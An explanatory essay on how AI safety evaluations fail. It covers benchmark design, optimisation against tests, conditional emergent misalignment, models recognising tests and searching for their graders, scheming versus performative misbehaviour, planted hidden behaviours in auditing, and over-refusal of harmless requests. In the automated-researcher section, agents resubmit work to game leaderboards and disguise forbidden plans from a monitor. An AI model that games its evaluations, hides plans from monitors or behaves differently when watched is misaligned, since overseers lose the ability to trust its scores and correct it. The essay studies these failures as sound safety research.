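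Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. If safety scores rise only from 80.0 to 80.9 between the least and most capable models, the correlation can be 1, but safety training that adds 5 points would put any of them first. Reporting how much safety scores change with capability would show how small the rise is. After adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarised the work in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the commenter nostalgebraist asked what the paper meant by "slope", which its methods section didn't define.

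If reviewers came to expect low correlations between safety benchmarks and general capability, designers would also have a reason to choose noisy or one-sided measures. A low correlation would therefore be a poor target, but reporting the correlation is still useful as a warning, because it takes little effort and can expose a misleading safety claim.

### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

A benchmark can be independent of capability and still have little connection to harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues examined that connection in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review first released in January 2026. They searched major machine-learning, language and fairness conferences and a preprint library for papers that mentioned both benchmarks and a safety-related term such as "alignment", "bias" or "privacy".

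The researchers then read the papers in batches and coded each benchmark by the risks it covered, how it measured them and how it linked its scores to the real world. New batches stopped revealing new patterns after 160 benchmarks, and the researchers continued to 210 to make sure. A second researcher checked each coding assignment.

| Finding | Benchmarks, out of 210 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
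| Tests only known risks with predetermined triggers | 170 (81%) | Search for new failures with automated attacks, outside contributors and groups of interacting models |
| Specifies the risks it covers | 72 (34%) | State what the test leaves out |
| Relies mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates | 166 (79%) | Estimate how often the failure would occur in real use |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 (17%), of which 14 justify the levels | Use established scales or research |
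| Grounds its definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 (38%) | Define the harm and say whose values decide |
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 (89%) | Record model versions, settings and sources of randomness, and update the tests |
| Uses only single exchanges with a model | 143 (68%) | Draw test cases from real conversations |

The researchers describe their exact counts as indicative. They stopped when they had found the main patterns and didn't draw a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for all safety benchmarks. Several of the percentages also depend on judgement, such as whether a risk was already "known". The pattern is still clear enough to support their main complaint that most of these tests count failures without estimating how much harm the failures would do.

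### Risk as engineers measure it

Engineers usually treat risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how bad its consequences would be. As a first step towards this, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate by how common the relevant requests are:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, such requests made up about 0.05% and 0.14% of queries, respectively. Together, these figures imply about 1.1 harmful responses per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 6.9 for hate or toxicity, a sixfold difference that is not apparent from the refusal rates alone. These estimates assume that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests, which would need to be checked.

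Adding severity requires more guesses. In a copyright example, the researchers multiply 3.6 million queries a year by a 1% share of relevant queries, a 0.6% failure rate, a 0.2% chance of legal action and average damages of $31,591, which gives about $14,000 a year. They present this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but writing out the factors lets critics challenge each one.

The researchers also built a trial benchmark about American teenagers' mental health. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave responses rated below "good" 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because the researchers assumed that about 20 times as many of these conversations took place on ChatGPT. A health agency could use that estimate to decide which company to contact first, but it would be a bad score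 for developers to compete on because a company could improve it by losing users.

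## What happens when models are optimised against safety tests

Even a well-designed safety test can become uninformative once developers use it to change their models. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of a test's scenarios, and the developer adjusts its training until it no longer misbehaves in any of them. The new training may have removed the cause, or it may have taught the model to behave well only in scenarios like those in the test. The score is the same either way, but in the second case the model will still misbehave with some users. Unlike safetywashing, this can happen to a developer that is working hard on safety and measuring a property that has little to do with general capability.

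### Training, selection and redesign

Developers can optimise a model against a safety test by training it on examples that resemble the test, by choosing among versions of the model according to their scores, or by redesigning the training method until the scores improve. In a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a user might state a wrong answer, and the model passes if it sticks to the right one.

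A developer that trains a model on conversations like those in the test rewards it for disagreeing with mistaken users. The model may learn to check claims before accepting them, or it may learn to disagree whenever a message contains a phrase such as "I think the answer is", and still praise bad business plans. Training reinforces any behaviour that earns the reward, and the narrow habit may be easier to learn than the general one.

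If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score on a sycophancy test, it may get the least sycophantic version. It may also get one that scored well by luck, or one that flatters users mostly in ways the test doesn't cover. Choosing a version doesn't change it, so selection can't produce a real fix if none of the 20 versions already has one.

Researchers who redesign the method are hill-climbing on the safety score. They may find a method that makes models more honest in general. But the scores can also lead to adaptive overfitting, where researchers settle on a method that works only on the kinds of conversation in the test, even if no test question enters the training data.

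### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer has 100 real and 100 superficial fixes to choose from. Real fixes pass the test 95% of the time and superficial ones 20% of the time, so 95 real fixes and 20 superficial ones pass. A fix that passes therefore has about an 83% chance (95/115) of being real.

If optimisation raises the superficial pass rate to 90%, then 95 of 100 real fixes and 90 of 100 superficial ones pass, and the probability that a passing fix is real falls to 95/185, or about 51%. It was 50% before the test, so passing provides almost no evidence that a fix is real.

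In general, if r is the share of fixes that are real, a is the pass rate of real fixes and b is the pass rate of superficial ones, then

P(real, given a pass) = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

A developer can lose this evidence without training on the test. Suppose results vary randomly between runs, and the developer tests each fix up to ten times, stopping at the first pass. A superficial fix with a 20% chance of passing each run will pass at least once 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% of the time. If the developer instead discards every fix that fails and makes a new one, each fix is tested only once, and the earlier figure of 83% does not change.

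| Situation | Share of fixes that are real | Real fixes that pass | Superficial fixes that pass | Chance that a passing fix is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test per fix | 50% | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| Up to ten tests per fix | 50% | Nearly 100% | 89% | 53% |
| Optimisation that helps superficial fixes pass | 50% | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Optimisation that also makes real fixes more common | 80% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
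| One test per fix, but few real fixes | 10% | 95% | 20% | 35% |

Discarding failures works only if some of the replacements are real fixes. If all the ideas come from one research team with a mistaken theory, real fixes may be rare, as in the table's last row. A long run of failures is a sign that they are.

Optimising against a safety test isn't always a mistake. If it raises the share of real fixes from 50% to 80%, the resulting model is about as likely to be sound as before, even though the test now hardly distinguishes real fixes from superficial ones. But the developer would need other evidence that the share had risen, because nearly every fix would pass whether or not it had.

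### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. After training on code with security flaws, for example, models have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested common ways of preventing or repairing it. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, sampled 100 answers to each, and had other models judge them. They then repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the bad training data.

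One common fix is to dilute bad data with good data. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It also did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, so a second standard test would not have revealed the problem either. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

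The results were similar when the bad data was insecure code:

| Fix | Model | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with ordinary helpful chats | GPT-4o | Instruction to answer in a code template | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | The same instruction | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | The same instruction | Near zero | 0.41% |
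| Have users request the insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A note that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

Another fix, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model is less likely to generalise from it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They then removed the instruction and asked the models their names. Seven of the ten trained models answered "Hitler" at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without the instruction. When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Some models also answered "Hitler" when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

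Of the fixes in the table, later training on helpful chats greatly reduced misbehaviour with and without the cue, whereas mixing the data left a serious problem that the standard questions hardly revealed. A developer who saw only the standard results couldn't tell these outcomes apart. Even a developer who knew the cue might miss the rarer problem, because at a rate of 0.41%, 100 independent samples have about a 66% chance of containing no misaligned answer.

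These experiments were small and artificial, and the researchers had added the bad data themselves, so they knew which cues to try. Developers might have a few bad examples in their data by accident and not know what those examples have in common. The study shows that a model can pass the usual tests for this problem and still have it, but it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial models.

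### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 US regulators found that Volkswagen cars switched to a cleaner mode during laboratory emissions tests. On the road, they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit (Gal, 2024, *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*). Volkswagen intended this deception, but a language model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone planning it, because tests differ from ordinary use in many small ways.

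Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk about Apollo Research's work on safety tests, describes a study that Apollo and OpenAI published in September 2025. The researchers compared early and late versions of an experimental OpenAI model from the same reinforcement-learning run. The share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test rose from 2% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one. The late version also regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it.

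According to Hobbhahn, this increase probably came from training on capabilities, so evaluation awareness may rise even when developers don't optimise against any safety test. Safety training can increase it too. Some of the safety training that Apollo and OpenAI gave the o3 model at least doubled its evaluation awareness. In one experiment, awareness rose even though they had first removed every training example whose reasoning mentioned a test.

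The two organisations also tested whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. The model covertly misbehaved more when they deleted remarks about being tested from its reasoning and let it continue, and less when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. The effect was partial, so the model's behaviour also depended on other things, perhaps including awareness that it didn't put into words.

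A simple model shows how this can distort a score. If a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does, testers will measure

10% × (1 − share of scenarios it recognises)

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in ordinary use but never when it recognises a safety test. If it recognised 20.6% of tests, evaluators would measure a misbehaviour rate of 7.9%. If it recognised 80%, they would measure 2%, although its behaviour in ordinary use had not changed. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported that test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning rose from 20% to 80% during training.

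Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could recognise tests when asked directly. They assembled 413 records of tests and 333 records of ordinary use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each record came from. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

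The exact figures depend on the method. Every model tended to rate Claude's conversations as more like ordinary use than other models' conversations, and which model had written a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The researchers partly corrected for this, and they also chose the questions that worked best for each model. The results show only that models can tell tests from ordinary use when asked, not how often they wonder without prompting whether they are being tested, or act on that suspicion.

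### Deference to researchers

When a model behaves differently in tests than elsewhere, people often interpret this as scheming, in which a model hides its real goals so that developers won't change them. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that the model may instead recognise that it is probably in an experiment and behave in ways it has learned safety researchers find interesting, including misbehaving.

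Their first piece of evidence is that models classified 15% to 55% of conversations as tests even when their instructions said they were in ordinary use. Text in the style of an AI researcher, with citations and technical vocabulary, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. Under the scheming explanation, a model that still suspects a test should behave well, yet in earlier experiments models misbehaved when told that nobody was monitoring them.

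Baek and colleagues then examined the internal activity of a smaller model as it processed examples of this behaviour. Activity associated with ratings increased more under monitoring than activity associated with getting caught or protecting goals. But they couldn't separate sycophancy from scheming in the model's internal activity. They also found that models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic became more sensitive to signs of a test.

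The argument against scheming is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers acknowledge that a sophisticated schemer might misbehave despite suspecting a test if it considered the signs unreliable. And a model that classifies 30% of conversations as tests and the other 70% as real could still be scheming in the 70%. The findings better support the more modest claim that a change in behaviour under testing doesn't by itself reveal a motive.

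How to interpret test results depends on the model's motive. A scheming model would look safer in a test than in use, while a model that acts out misbehaviour for researchers might look more dangerous. A developer that trained the second model to stop doing this could lower the measured rate of misbehaviour without making ordinary users any safer.

### Making alignment auditing a matter of scores

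Marks (2025) nevertheless argues, in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, that safety research has suffered from having too few scores to compete on. He focuses on alignment auditing, in which investigators look for hidden goals or bad tendencies in a model, and suggests that researchers try to build tools that help an AI investigator succeed more often on a standard set of test cases.

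Without an agreed measure, he writes, new researchers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are succeeding, and the field defers to a few prominent people who may be wrong. For instance, someone who studies the differences between two versions of a model currently has to judge whether the results look plausible. Under the proposal, they would give their method to an investigator and check whether the investigator found more of the planted problems with it.

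The test cases are usually models that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait. Because the researchers know what the trait is, they can count an investigator's misses as well as its false alarms. In Anthropic's first exercise of this kind, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective without knowing what the objective was.

However, a planted trait may be unlike anything that arises naturally. Current models often fail to hide information, so an investigator may succeed just by questioning them in many different ways. That might not work on a more capable model that concealed its aims well. Marks shares part of this worry and wants some test cases based on faults found in released models. He also admits that his team had only one good test case, so they had to use it both to develop their investigator and to measure its success.

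Richard Ngo made a deeper objection in the comments, arguing that the most valuable science produces new concepts, which nobody can compare with the old ones by score, and that machine learning's habit of chasing numbers is part of the reason alignment is a problem. Marks replied that someone with a real insight should be able to solve a problem that others can't. This is a good reason to use scores to check ideas, but it doesn't settle how much of the field should organise itself around one set of problems chosen in advance.

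Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since built more test cases. Their *AuditBench* contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation. They varied the training that planted each behaviour and the training that stopped the model from confessing, and have used the collection to compare auditing tools. Testing on many models makes it harder for a tool to succeed by suiting only one, although researchers still chose and planted every behaviour.

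### Automated researchers and ten known failures

AI agents can now do this kind of optimisation quickly. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to lower their measured rates of sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger study of ten failures, including deception, prompt injection and made-up claims.

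For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings on a forum and a leaderboard. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

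share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The program combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares of the gap closed on each of the n benchmarks and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, an ordinary average gives 63%, but the geometric mean gives 43%. A method scores zero overall if it leaves even one benchmark unimproved.

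The researchers took several other precautions against overfitting:

| Precaution | What it guards against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agents submit trained models and never see the test questions | Memorising answers | Learning from repeated scores |
| Agents must improve several benchmarks at once | Methods that suit a single test | Weaknesses that all the tests share |
| Another AI model reads the code before each run | Training on test data or copying a stronger model | Plans that an agent disguises well |
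| A hidden benchmark for each failure | Methods that suit only the known benchmarks | Inflation from using it to choose methods for the later checks |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | Overfitting to fixed questions | Behaviour that its scenarios don't trigger |

The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks for all ten failures. The researchers then used those benchmarks to choose one of the leading methods for each failure and tested it with Petri, which had played no part in the choice. The chosen methods reduced misbehaviour in almost every comparison and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are good evidence that the agents did more than tune their methods to the benchmarks.

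Chen and colleagues go a little too far when they write that an agent can't overfit a benchmark whose questions it never sees. The agents knew the benchmarks' names and received a score after every attempt, which can be enough to overfit. When the researchers let agents optimise against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so using several different tests seems to have been important to the study's success.

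A monitor also detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score, the same tactic that raises the superficial pass rate from 20% to 89% in the earlier example. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the methods the researchers reported came from a detected attempt to cheat.

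The comparison with people is less convincing than the safety results. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the best human idea closed 20%. But the 28 human researchers each had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts.

In a further experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This time the agent had optimised against Petri, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The 65% score is therefore weaker evidence than the less prominent results on the small models.

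The study also covers only failures that people can already measure. An earlier version was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title sensibly drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when research is harder to check, automated work could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that wasn't safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

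### Refusing harmless requests

A model can get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests by refusing everything. Training a model to score well on such a test can therefore cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, it might refuse to say which household chemicals are dangerous to mix.

Because harmful requests are usually rare, a small rise in over-refusal can affect more people than the intended safety improvement. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and safety training raises the refusal rate from 80% to 98% for harmful requests and from 1% to 5% for harmless ones. Per 1,000 requests, the model gives about two fewer harmful answers but refuses about 40 more harmless requests. That might be worthwhile if the harm is severe enough, but the developer can't judge this without also measuring refusals of harmless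 requests.

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. A model could pass all three checks and still refuse more medical questions. In their experiments on larger models, including the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they also rejected methods that increased over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. This closes that loophole, though models can also be optimised against a fixed set of harmless requests.

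Designers seldom find every loophole in advance. Gal helped run a contest for programs that mark brain tumours on scans and show which markings are uncertain. The organisers first considered penalising programs that labelled healthy tissue as a tumour, but a program could avoid the penalty by never reporting a tumour. They rewrote the metric several times before launch. Contestants still found ways to raise their safety scores without making safer programs, so the organisers revised the metric again for the next year's contest.

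### Keeping some evidence in reserve

The most direct remedy is to keep a test that nobody uses for training or selection. In the earlier example, half of the fixes are real and optimisation has raised the pass rate of superficial fixes to 90%. If those superficial fixes pass a new, independent test only 20% of the time, a fix that passes both tests has about an 83% chance of being real, so the new test restores the lost evidence. But tests of the same property often miss the same failures. If 70% of the superficial fixes that passed the old test also pass the new one, the chance is only 59%.

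If a model fails a reserve test and the developer redesigns its training in response, that test also becomes part of the optimisation and is less useful as an independent check. Ignoring the failure would be worse, so developers need a supply of reserve tests, or an outside organisation that can write new ones. Gal recommends that the people who design a safety metric shouldn't also be the ones who try to make the model fail, because the two roles have conflicting incentives. Someone who does both may be tempted to attack gently or leave loopholes open.

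Testers can also keep changing the scenarios, which makes it harder for a model to learn their surface features. But this makes scores from different versions harder to compare. Testers can also vary only the details they think of, so they may miss some that affect the model's behaviour.

Realistic scenarios are also hard to build. Hobbhahn says his team now spends part of its time making tests convincing to models, and sometimes has to fit a scenario to a model's factual errors. In a test about a successor system, OpenAI's o4-mini rejected any next model other than GPT-5, so the team had to change the whole set-up.

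Developers can also keep some signals out of the reward. They might read a model's reasoning for signs of deception or evaluation awareness without ever rewarding or penalising the model for what it writes there. If they penalised every mention of a test, the model might stop mentioning tests while still recognising them. Hobbhahn worries that any attempt to reduce evaluation awareness could have this effect.

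Models can still be optimised against a signal that is kept out of the reward. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected training methods that increased measured evaluation awareness. That is a reasonable precaution, but an agent that tries enough methods could end up with one that only makes awareness harder to detect. Developers who act on a warning sign inevitably select for models that don't show it, so they have to decide which signs to act on during development and which to save for the final check.

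Researchers could measure how quickly a detection method stops being useful when models are trained against it, using models with planted behaviours like those in *AuditBench*. They could train a model until one method no longer found the behaviour, then check how often the behaviour still occurred and whether other methods could find it. If the other methods still worked, a developer could optimise against one and keep the rest for testing. If they all failed together, having many tests would provide much less protection than a developer might expect.
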